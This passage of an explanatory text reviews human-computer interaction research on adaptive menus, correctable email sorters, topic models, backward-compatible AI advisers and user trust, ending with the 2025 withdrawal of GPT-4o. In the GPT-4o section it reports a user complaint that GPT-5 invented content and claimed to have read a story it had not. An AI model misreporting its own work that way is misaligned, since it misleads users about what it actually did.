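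The break-even accuracy depends heavily on how much time a miss wastes. If a correct prediction saves g seconds and a miss wastes c, always checking the predicted items first saves time on average only when p, the chance that the prediction is right, exceeds c/(g + c). In Office 2000, a miss could mean waiting a few seconds for the long menu. If c is 3 and g is 1, the menu has to be right more than 75% of the time.

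These calculations assume that the rest of the menu stays in place. If commands move, the user also loses time in the ordinary menu because she can't rely on remembered positions. If this adds 0.3 seconds to every command outside the predicted area, the user who always looks there first needs an accuracy above 47% to save time, and even the user with perfect foresight needs an accuracy above 23%.

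### Who should move the commands?

Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), tested menus in which commands did move. They used split menus, which set four items apart at the top, and compared three ways of choosing the four:

- In the **static** menu they never changed. The experimenters had picked the four items that each participant would need most.
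- The **adaptive** menu began with the same four, then kept two for frequent use and two for recent use. When the participant chose an item from lower down, it moved to the top. It displaced either the least recent of the recent items or the least frequent of the frequent ones, whichever she had used less.
- The **adaptable** menu began with nothing at the top, and the participant moved items there herself by clicking arrows.

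The 27 participants were students, and the fastest third earned an extra $10. The menu choices came from 20 weeks of an office assistant's real work in Word, but the names were disguised (the File menu became a list of cities, for instance) so that nobody could benefit from knowing the program. Participants made the same 200 selections twice with each kind of menu, and could customise the adaptable menu only in the break between the two rounds.

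| | Time for 200 selections, second round | Same, only the 22 who customised | Ranked it first overall | Found it most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 s | 302 s | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptive | 332 s | 327 s | 8 | 15 |
| Adaptable | 319 s | 301 s | 15 | 1 |

The adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, regardless of the order in which people tried them. But the static menu had an advantage that no designer of a real menu could give it: the experimenters knew the whole task in advance, so they could fill it with the best possible four items. A fairer comparison is with the adaptable menu in the first round, when nobody had customised it and it was an ordinary menu with no shortcuts. People took 411 seconds with that menu and 354 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu may therefore have been a good deal better than what most people had, even though it was slower than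 the static menu in the experiment.

The adaptable menu did well only if people customised it. Five of the 27 participants didn't do so properly, and four of those five had used this menu first, before they could see from the other two why it helps to have common items at the top. When people used the adaptable menu first, it was slower than the static menu. *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), Findlater's master's thesis, reports a follow-up study on whether seeing other menus makes people more willing to customise. The follow-up had little statistical power and found no significant effect.

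Customising also took an average of 142 seconds, which the timings don't include. People who customised saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. Those 200 selections represented roughly four weeks of the assistant's work, so she would need about five months to recover the time spent customising.

Only four people liked the static menu best, although no other menu was faster, and 16 thought they were most efficient with the menu they had arranged themselves. Findlater and McGrenere had no firm explanation for this. Their results suggest that having control makes people feel faster. That feeling has some value, but it makes a survey a poor way to find out whether a menu saves time. Fifteen people liked the self-arranged menu best and eight preferred the adaptive one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the eight were strongly in favour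 of it.

### Copying instead of moving

A menu can adapt while keeping its fixed layout. The Start menu in Windows XP copied a few programs to its top level and left the full list intact. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call such a design elective because users can ignore the copies and keep using the full list. They report that an elective split interface was faster and better liked than the original kind, which moves items. They also point to how often the layout changes. The first split menus changed once during a study and were faster than ordinary menus, whereas the adaptive menus of 2004 could change after every selection.

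Gajos and colleagues used the elective design in their experiment, adding a toolbar to a modified version of Word, well away from the normal buttons, that always held copies of eight commands. The screen showed a picture of a button, and the participant had to find and click it, either on this toolbar or in its usual place inside a pop-up menu. Each of the 23 participants did this 60 times in each of four conditions. Across the conditions, the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time, and it either held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out, or changed at random.

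The random toolbar stood in for a learning algorithm too complicated to understand. Because the experimenters had fixed its contents beforehand, they could make it as accurate as the predictable one.

| | Random, 50% | Predictable, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |
| Used the toolbar when it held the right button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
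| "In control" (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating" (out of 7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" (out of 7) | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |

Raising the accuracy cut the time by about 10%. Making the toolbar predictable had no significant effect on speed. The invented example implies that foresight should let a predictable toolbar with 50% accuracy keep up with a random one with 70% accuracy, but in the experiment the predictable one was 23 seconds slower.

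Eye-tracking data suggest a likely reason. In extra sessions, participants who looked at the toolbar first failed to find the button there 41% of the time when the toolbar's contents were random and 34% when they were predictable. Each failed look took 0.6 seconds, so the seven-point difference saved at most 0.04 seconds per command. Participants evidently did not always predict the contents even when they knew the rule. Doing so required remembering the last eight buttons they had clicked, and it may have been quicker just to look. The eye-tracking sample was small, with 22 task sets from 16 people.

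Predictability did affect satisfaction, increasing people's sense of control about as much as the extra accuracy did. Accuracy had the larger effect on frustration and on how useful the toolbar seemed. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more, and concluded that an algorithm users can't understand can be worth having if it is much more accurate. They add that neither quality fully makes up for losing the other.

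It is still unclear how much more accurate a learning algorithm must be. The experimenters could simply raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, but a real algorithm might beat a list of recent commands by far less. Each condition also lasted only about three minutes, which is too short for users to apply a rule without thinking about it.

Participants judged the toolbar's accuracy well, estimating the 50% and 70% levels at 50.0% and 69.0% on average. But with the random toolbar they had little idea when it would help, so their trust could match its reliability only on average. Many assumed that it was predicting what they needed, which it wasn't. When the toolbar did contain the right button, they failed to use it 29% of the time at 50% accuracy and 14% of the time at 70%. The eye-tracking suggests that this under-reliance came partly from not looking at the toolbar. Participants looked there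 first 66% of the time at the lower accuracy and 79% at the higher. Ten of them wanted the toolbar closer to the buttons' usual places, where they would have noticed its suggestions without looking elsewhere.

### The commands people stop seeing

When users search a menu, they read the names of other commands and can learn what else the program does. A menu that accurately predicts the command they want removes the search and, with it, this chance to learn. Findlater and McGrenere examined this problem in *Beyond Performance* (2010). Cisternas summarises its three experiments in *Personalization*, a set of course slides.

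The first study used PowerPoint. One group did an initial task with a minimal interface, another with the full interface, and a third with the full interface, where certain features were marked. Everyone then did a harder task with the full interface. The minimal interface helped people with the initial task, but its users recognised fewer of the features they hadn't used. Marking features made little difference.

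Unlike that version, the second experiment hid no features, yet people with more accurate menus still tended to be less aware of the other items. It compared adaptive split menus that were right 50% or 78% of the time with a control menu. A small screen also lowered awareness, but adaptation helps most on small screens because finding anything on them is slow. Findlater and Gajos report that accurate menus improved speed and satisfaction more there than on a desktop.

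Failing to recognise a command in a test is harmless if the user can find it when she needs it, so the third experiment tested this directly. Thirty people each practised with menus that adapted with high accuracy, menus that adapted with low accuracy and menus that did not adapt, and then had to select items they had not used during practice. The experimenters added three items to the control menus so that all the menus were equally long. According to Findlater and Gajos, high accuracy made people worse at new tasks.

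Higher accuracy can save a user time now but slow her down later, when she needs an unfamiliar command. In the earlier example, a user who always looks at the predicted area first saves 0.32 seconds per command when accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. Suppose that, having read less of the menu, she takes 4 seconds longer to find a command she has never used. She then loses time overall if more than about 7% of her commands are new to her. Someone who types the same kind of letter every day will stay well below that share, but someone learning a complicated design program may not. The person learning the program also has no obvious reason to complain, because she works quickly, is satisfied, and doesn't know about the commands she hasn't found.

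Ephemeral adaptation keeps every command in its usual place. The predicted commands appear as soon as the menu opens, and the rest fade in gradually. Findlater, in *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* (2009), found it faster than a traditional menu. People don't have to relearn positions, but because the technique draws the eye to the predicted commands, it could plausibly leave them just as unaware of the others. A more direct remedy, listed by Cisternas, is to introduce users to new features deliberately, which would sometimes require a menu to display a command because the user had never chosen it.

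None of these experiments tested an interface that a language model generates for each user. Their menus and toolbars rearranged commands but kept the same names and functions. In the toolbar experiment, every command also remained in its old place, so a wrong prediction wasted little more than a glance. A generated interface can move, rename, merge or leave out controls. If it keeps no fixed menu to fall back on, a wrong prediction is much harder to recover from, so its predictions need to be more accurate.

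## An email sorter that shows its reasons and accepts corrections

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter with a learned profile that its user can read and edit, unlike the one behind Office 2000's menus. EluciDebug predicts which folder a message belongs in, shows which words counted towards the prediction, and lets the user change how much each word counts. This exchange, in which the system explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation, is called explanatory debugging and was first proposed in *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010).

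Kulesza and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who gets email from her colleague Bob about both work and hockey. With an ordinary sorter, she would move one of Bob's hockey messages to her sports folder and hope that the program learned from the topic and not from the sender. The Nest's owners had the same difficulty when they turned the dial. In EluciDebug, Alice can add "hockey" to the list of words that matter. She also doesn't have to wait for enough examples to train the program, a wait that could last until the hockey season is over.

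### How the sorter weighs words

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the sizes of the folders, so a folder with twice as many messages as another begins with odds of 2 to 1. For each word in the message, it then multiplies the odds by how much more common the word is in one folder than in the other:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (word 1's ratio) × (word 2's ratio) × …

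Suppose Alice has a hockey folder and a baseball folder of equal size, and Bob writes, "See you at the rink, then a pitcher at Joe's." "Rink" is 8 times as common in the hockey folder as in the baseball folder, "pitcher" is 10 times as common in the baseball folder as in the hockey folder, and the other words are equally common in both. The odds of hockey are 8 to 10, a probability of 8/18, or 44%, so the program picks baseball.

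Alice knows that "pitcher" in this email means a pitcher of beer, so she halves the word's weight to 5 to 1. The odds are now 8 to 5 in favor of hockey. This raises the probability of hockey to 8/13, or 62%, so the program now picks hockey.

The program makes this change by adding imaginary occurrences of the word. Like most naive Bayes classifiers, it already adds one to every count, because otherwise a single word that had never appeared in a folder would rule that folder out. If "pitcher" appears nine times in the baseball folder and never in the hockey folder, the adjusted counts are 10 and 1. When Alice drags up the word's hockey bar, the program adds another imaginary occurrence there, and the counts become 10 and 2. This example assumes the folders contain about the same number of words in total. A fixed addition would matter less as the folders filled up, so EluciDebug is designed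 to rescale it as the real counts grow.

### Principles for explanations and corrections

Kulesza and colleagues set out three principles for explanations. An explanation should be sound, describing the model that makes the predictions and not a simplified substitute. It should be complete, covering everything the model uses, including the sizes of the folders, and it should not overwhelm the user. The last two conflict, because a mailbox contains thousands of different words. EluciDebug therefore starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, and the user can add others.

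Four more principles apply to corrections. The user should be able to make them in the explanation itself and to undo them. The system should always honour them and show the effect of each small change. To support the principle of always honouring corrections, the researchers cite Yang and Newman's finding that Nest owners gave up correcting a thermostat that seemed to disregard them.

EluciDebug has unlimited undo. Arrows mark every rise or fall in the program's confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have just switched folders. After weakening "pitcher", Alice would see at once which other messages had moved. *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020) supports this kind of display. People preferred a recommender, and rated it as more transparent, when it previewed the effects of their actions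 and highlighted what had changed.

### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

The researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, which they could correct only by putting messages in the right folder. Everyone started with 1,185 unsorted messages and ten sorted ones, five about hockey and five about baseball. They had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

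The F1 score in the table measures accuracy, and a perfect score is 1. It combines what share of the messages the program put in a folder belong there with what share of the messages that belong there the program found.

| Average per participant | Full program | Sorting messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | none |
| F1 score at the end | 0.85 | 0.77 |
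| F1 score when retrained on all words, using only the sorted messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program made fewer corrections than the other group and ended up with a more accurate sorter. Each of their corrections improved the F1 score about twice as much.

This result is less impressive when compared with the scores after retraining. During the experiment, the comparison group's sorter could use only ten words at a time. When the researchers later retrained it on every word in the messages that participants had sorted, its score rose from 0.77 to 0.94. The other group's sorter, retrained the same way without any word corrections, scored 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 it had reached with them. The short word list made the sorter easier to explain, but it seems to have lowered accuracy considerably, and the word corrections only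 partly made up for the loss.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that sorting many messages may be the better method when sorting is quick and there are plenty of messages. They also found that having word controls discouraged people from sorting. Three people with the full program sorted no messages, whereas everyone in the comparison group sorted at least 56.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants three short messages about swimming and tennis and told them the program had learned only from these. Participants then predicted where the program would put 12 new messages and gave their reasons. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in marked only the reasons, giving two points for a correct reason and one point for a partly correct reason.

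The group with explanations scored 52% higher, mainly because they recognised that words with no obvious connection to a sport could also count. But during the test they could see a list of the program's important words, and the comparison group could not. The test therefore shows that people could use the explanation to predict what the program would do, but it is weaker evidence that they had built a mental model they could use without the list.

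Most people in both groups gave no correct answers about the effect of folder size, although the full program showed it in a bar chart. If Alice's hockey folder had been twice the size of her baseball folder, Bob's message would have had a 62% chance of being hockey before she changed anything. A user who doesn't know that folder size matters may blame a word for a mistake caused by uneven folders, and so make a bad correction.

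Participants rated the full program 4.8 out of 6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.3 for the comparison version, and did not report that it took more effort. One member of the comparison group remarked, "That was a long 30 minutes." But the experiment asked participants to improve the sorter, and people with their own email to answer may seldom open a list of word weights, just as Nest owners stopped looking at their schedules.

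### When the system ignores a correction

A naive Bayes classifier can easily apply a correction because it only has to change one word's counts. Other models have to balance the user's request against the data. Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Digging into User Control* with topic models, which group documents by theme without any existing folders and show each theme as a list of its most typical words.

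The researchers analysed the work of 95 people who organised about 9,000 airline complaints from Twitter. Participants could add, remove or reorder the words in a topic, and merge, split or delete whole topics. The program had three versions, with the same controls but different methods of fitting the corrections into the model.

One version largely ignored changes to the order of words. When a user moved a word, it travelled on average only 6% of the distance she had asked for, compared with 53% and 67% in the other two versions. Users gave this version 2.9 out of 7 for reordering words as they wanted, and gave the others 5.2 and 4.9. They also stopped working on the task a little sooner with this version, after 31 minutes instead of 33 or 35. The researchers suggest that some may have given up because the program seemed to ignore them.

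Corrections also changed topics the user hadn't touched. Each correction replaced about 12% of the words in those topics in two of the versions, and 3% in the third. One user thought it was "cool" that the word list updated itself after she added a word, while another removed a word, found it again in a later topic and wrote "bad ml!" Users complained most often about speed, since an update took 15 to 20 seconds on average.

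Nearly everyone (98%) thought they had improved the topics, but a standard measure of how well the words in a topic belong together improved for only 42%. The measure uses only the top words of each topic, so it may have missed improvements that mattered to the users. Even so, people's satisfaction with their own corrections is poor evidence that the corrections worked. That satisfaction may also explain why they pressed the undo button only 58 times in roughly 3,000 changes, since the button protects people only from mistakes they notice.

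Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend letting users lock the parts of a model they are happy with, and explaining why when the program can't apply a correction. They also mention the possibility of changing the word list on the screen without changing the model underneath. Users might feel that the program had accepted their correction, but the list would no longer accurately explain the model, and they would trust the program because of a change it had not made.

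### Fixing one message and misfiling another

A system that follows every correction can misfile other emails as a result. Alice's change to "pitcher" applies to all her email, including a baseball report that says, "The pitcher put ice on his shoulder." If "ice" favours hockey by 6 to 1, the odds of baseball were 10 to 6 before her correction, a probability of about 63%. Afterwards they are 5 to 6, or about 45%, so the system puts the report in the hockey folder.

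Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether this kind of editing helps overall. They asked 25 people who work with machine learning to improve a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The program, trained on 400 reviews, presented 56 influential words one at a time, and participants decided whether to keep or drop each one. For each word, the program showed how accurate it would be with and without it on a separate set of 100 reviews.

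On those 100 reviews, the average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that nobody had used for feedback, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop that could be due to chance. The participants had overfitted the program, tailoring it to quirks of the 100 reviews that other reviews did not share. A user in their position would see the score rise and trust the program more, although it had become no better at classifying new reviews.

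Wu and colleagues then simulated users following various editing strategies, and tested each strategy on three sets of texts and three types of classifier. One strategy was to take the worst-classified document, change words until the classifier got it right, and go on to the next. None of the strategies significantly improved accuracy on new texts.

These results are compatible with the gains in EluciDebug, which began with only ten sorted messages. At that stage, a person who knows that "rink" belongs with hockey can tell the program something it has had no chance to learn. After 400 examples, it has probably learned most of the useful words. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback about words helped with at most 50 training documents. They tested only adding and removing words, so their results don't directly apply to changing a word's weight.

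Alice has another advantage over their participants because she decides what belongs in her folders, while they had to guess how strangers express an opinion of a film. She might also notice from the grey background that the report about the pitcher's shoulder had moved, though it gives her no warning about messages that haven't arrived yet.

### Exact penalties that shoppers misread

An explanation can be completely sound and still confuse people. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) studies a chatbot that recommends laptops. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed formula ranks the laptops, giving each one a penalty for every way it falls short of what the shopper wants. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a chart and a written summary, from which the shopper can open a table of the exact penalties.

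Seven people tried it, and four had trouble interpreting the explanation, which the researchers rated as the most serious problem in the study. One asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" and wanted the raw numbers. Another wanted the best match, but the table measured mismatch, so a higher number "points me in the wrong direction". One participant was confused when a laptop dropped in the ranking because of its storage, a requirement the participant had never mentioned but the chatbot had inferred from the conversation.

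Participants could read the penalties but not change them, whereas EluciDebug users can drag a bar they don't understand and see what happens to their messages. Some of the laptop shoppers asked for similar direct controls, such as filters or sorting by price. Schott and colleagues propose adding these controls. They also suggest describing how well each laptop matches instead of how far it falls short, and asking shoppers to confirm any requirement the chatbot has inferred. The study had only seven participants and no comparison version, so it can't show how common these problems are or whether the proposed changes would solve them. Six of the seven said they would still use or try such an adviser, mostly because it saved effort.

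### Why a neural network is harder to correct

Explanatory debugging works well with naive Bayes because each word has one weight for each folder, and that weight means the same thing in every message. A neural network, the type of model behind current chatbots, has no single weight linking a word to a folder. It turns each word into many numbers and combines them in successive layers. Each of its internal weights helps process many different words, and a word's influence depends on the words around it.

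A network might, for example, treat "pitcher" as strong evidence of baseball when it appears with "inning" and as evidence against baseball when it appears with "beer". It could therefore have filed Bob's message correctly without Alice's help. But if it made a mistake, she would have no single number to halve, and changing one of its internal weights could affect messages that had nothing to do with pitchers.

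One way round this is to explain the network with a simpler model that imitates it, such as a decision tree, which works through a series of yes-or-no questions. Kulesza and colleagues point out that this makes the explanation less sound, because it describes a different model. Editing the tree would also leave the network unchanged, so users couldn't correct the network through the explanation.

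Another approach is to calculate, after a decision, how much each input contributed to it. Sunny (2025), in *Trust in Transparency*, used such scores in a mock loan system, which he tested on seven neighbours and friends. One of them could tell that income counted for more than sex, but not how much more. A clearer display might have solved that problem, but the score would still describe only one decision, and changing it would not change the model.

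For networks that classify images, the usual equivalent is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes heatmaps as one of relatively few ways to explain and revise such networks. A user could mark the part of the picture that should have counted, but the network would need further training, which adjusts many weights at once. As with the topic models, the correction might have little effect or might also change other results.

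Alice could also write her correction as a note, such as "When Bob mentions a pitcher, he means beer." Some chatbots similarly let people edit written memories, and some feeds let them edit a profile of their interests. The note would be easy to read and delete, but the network would interpret it together with the rest of the message, and Alice could not look up how much it affected the sorting.

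## An adviser that changes after its user has learned when to trust it

A user who can't correct a neural network can still learn when to doubt it. She may notice, for example, that a chatbot is good at recipes and bad at train times, and check only the train times. This works as long as the chatbot keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. When its maker replaces the model with a better one, the new model will make fewer mistakes, but some may be about recipes, which she doesn't check.

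Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new mistakes, so she may make worse decisions about some of those patients even though the software is more accurate overall.

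### A game about defective boxes

To study this, the researchers built a web game called CAJA. The player sees box-like objects on an assembly line and has to decide whether each is defective. An automated adviser named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it, or press a "compute" button that always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting right advice earns 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice loses 16 cents.

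The game decides at random which objects are defective, so players can't get better at judging the objects themselves, only at recognizing when the adviser is wrong. The adviser starts out right 80% of the time, and its mistakes follow a rule about features the player can see. For instance, it might be wrong about every blue square.

With these payoffs, a player who accepts all 100 answers earns nothing, because the 80 right ones gain 4 cents each and the 20 wrong ones lose 16 cents each. A player who knows the rule accepts the 80 right answers, computes the other 20 and earns $3.20. Accepting an answer pays only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. The score therefore measures how well a player knows the adviser's mistakes. This knowledge is hard to isolate in real doctors because they also differ in medical skill.

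### Which mistakes people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to find out which patterns of mistakes people can learn. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On average, the workers' scores came closer to the best possible score as they played.

One worker, for example, had an adviser that was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss she learned to override it on small red circles, but she kept accepting its advice about small blue ones and lost money several times before she learned to override those too. Then she accepted its advice about a small red circle and lost again. She began overriding it on all small circles, whatever their colour, only after that loss. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

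Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", accounted for all the mistakes than when two separate combinations did. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since each mistake then had more possible explanations.

Random mistakes were the hardest to learn. In one version, the adviser was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who chose the better action stayed close to half throughout. When the adviser made mistakes only on objects that fitted the rule, the share rose over time and reached 100%, even if the adviser was sometimes right about those objects.

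Knowing the rule is also worth less when some mistakes fall outside it. Accepting advice about an object that doesn't fit the rule earns 4 cents if the adviser is always right about such objects. If it is right 85% of the time, accepting earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. A player who knows the rule will still lose 16 cents on about one in seven of the answers she accepts, and each loss gives her reason to doubt her rule. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how easy they are to use well, as with the toolbars whose contents users could foresee.

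These results probably overstate how well people learn. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude those who weren't trying, but this would also have removed people who tried and failed to learn the rule.

### A better adviser and a lower score

In the update experiment, each player judged 150 objects. After the 75th, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In one group, its mistakes still followed the old rule. In a second group, the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new mistakes. For example, an adviser that had been wrong about all blue squares might now be wrong only about small ones. In a third group, the update was incompatible, and the adviser began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly.

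Bansal and colleagues found that the compatible update raised players' scores. Players given the incompatible update scored lower than those given no update, because they had to learn a new rule. Their scores fell after the change and later levelled off again.

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers defined a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

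compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose a new version is right about 90 objects out of 100 instead of 80. It has corrected 18 of the 20 old mistakes, but it gets 8 of the other 80 wrong. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. A player who had learned exactly which objects the old version got wrong, and who still trusts the adviser on the same 80 objects, gains 72 × 4 cents and loses 8 × 16 cents. She earns $1.60, half of what she earned with the less accurate version.

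| Earnings over 100 objects | Trusts the same 80 answers as before | Accepts everything | Knows the current mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80 right | $3.20 | $0 | $3.20 |
| New version, 90 right, compatibility 0.9 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| New version, 90 right, compatibility 1 | $3.20 | $2.00 | $3.60 |

After the incompatible update, the expert on the old version earns less than someone who knows nothing about the adviser and accepts all its answers. Each new mistake by the adviser costs the expert 20 cents, because she loses 16 cents where she used to gain 4. If compatibility falls below 0.8, she loses money overall.

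She can eventually earn more overall if she learns the adviser's new mistakes. Until then she earns 1.6 cents less per object than before the update, and afterwards 0.4 cents more. If relearning takes 50 objects, she needs another 200 to make up the loss, and a second update of the same kind might arrive before then. The players in the experiment had only 75 objects after the update, which was enough to show the disruption but perhaps too few to show whether the more accurate adviser would eventually have raised their total earnings.

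Even a compatible update brings no benefit until the user changes her behaviour. If she keeps pressing "compute" for every blue square, she will earn what she did before. This under-reliance costs her less than the over-reliance that an incompatible update causes, but it may last longer, because nothing goes wrong to draw her attention to it.

### Penalising new mistakes

Developers don't usually check for compatibility, and ordinary training doesn't produce it. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared how well they predicted whether convicts would reoffend, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would fail to repay. They did this with two types of classifier. The second version performed better in all six comparisons, but its compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. With the payoffs of the game, a user who knew the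 first version's mistakes perfectly would have lost money after any of these updates. Training on 25 times as much data is a drastic update, though, and a smaller one would probably introduce fewer new mistakes.

The researchers' remedy is to make new mistakes more expensive during training. A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as it gives less probability to the right answer. They added a second term:

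total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

The weight λ sets how much compatibility matters. Suppose the new version gives the right answer a probability of 40%, so the ordinary loss is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. If the old version also got this case wrong, the loss stays at 0.92. If the old version got it right and λ is 1, the loss doubles to about 1.83, so training does more to correct this case than an equally bad mistake that users already expect.

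Training with this penalty loses some accuracy, because it may give up several improvements to avoid one new mistake. In the three tasks, raising λ made the update more compatible with little loss of performance up to about half-way along the range, after which the loss became steeper. A developer can therefore make an update somewhat more compatible without losing much accuracy, but full compatibility may require sacrificing too much.

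The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities. This worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. One variant also pushed the new version to copy the old version's mistakes.

Another option is to explain the update to users. Bansal and colleagues consider this useful but often impractical, because updates may be frequent, each can change many answers, and it may be impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand.

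### Five confident mistakes

If the adviser displayed how sure it was of each answer, the user could rely less on her memory of its past mistakes. But she would then need to trust the displayed confidence, which a bad update can also make wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested how people's trust changes when a system is briefly confident and wrong.

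Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence percentage from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was correct and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement. They then saw the result and won or lost their bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

The system was normally right about 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw only these normal questions. Another group saw ten of them, then five that the system answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, and then 45 more normal ones. Over the whole experiment, the control group bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the group that saw the confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

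The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

Late in the experiment, people who had seen five confident mistakes could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still bet about a fifth less. Assuming the size of a bet was unrelated to whether it won, they would have earned about 4.2 cents per question at that stage, compared with about 5.4 cents if they had bet as much as the control group.

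Participants could also bet that an answer was wrong, so the bets measured trust in their own reading of the confidence display rather than just trust in the system's answers. Their caution was reasonable, because a third of the first 15 answers had been wrong despite being shown with high confidence, and nobody told participants that the fault was over. The experiment did not test whether telling them would restore trust, which would be useful to know.

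Five right answers that the adviser gave with very low confidence harmed people's bets less than confident mistakes did. But they lowered later earnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In another experiment, the system answered questions on mathematics and trivia, and made its confident mistakes in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. The controllers in Lee and See's review were independent, but here one system gave all the answers, so users had some reason to be more careful with both subjects.

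Trust did not fully recover over the next 45 questions, but the whole experiment took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that people who use an assistant now and then over several weeks may get over its mistakes more easily.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the standard model for 451 days, so some people had known it far longer than anyone gets to know an adviser in an experiment. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. Ordinary users, however, had received no warning. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

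Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag over nine days that August. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. These groups overlapped, and most posts fell into neither.

The people who depended on GPT-4o for their work had most in common with the players in the assembly-line game. They had learned its quirks and how to word their requests, and had built routines around its answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a complaint that closely fits the definition of an incompatible update. The user had relied on GPT-4o for sharp criticism of fiction, but GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and then claimed to have read a story that it clearly hadn't.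 One complaint can't show that GPT-5 was worse at this in general, but improvements at other tasks would not have helped this user.

Emotional attachment is harder to describe in terms of right and wrong answers. One person who had named the assistant Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A compatibility penalty would not have helped, because a new model could answer correctly every question the old one did and still have a different manner.

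Users called the newer GPT models "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of these models, disputes the claim that the newer ones had lost their empathy. If the paper is right, users noticed a real change but misidentified it, much as the Nest owners guessed at reasons for their thermostat's behaviour.

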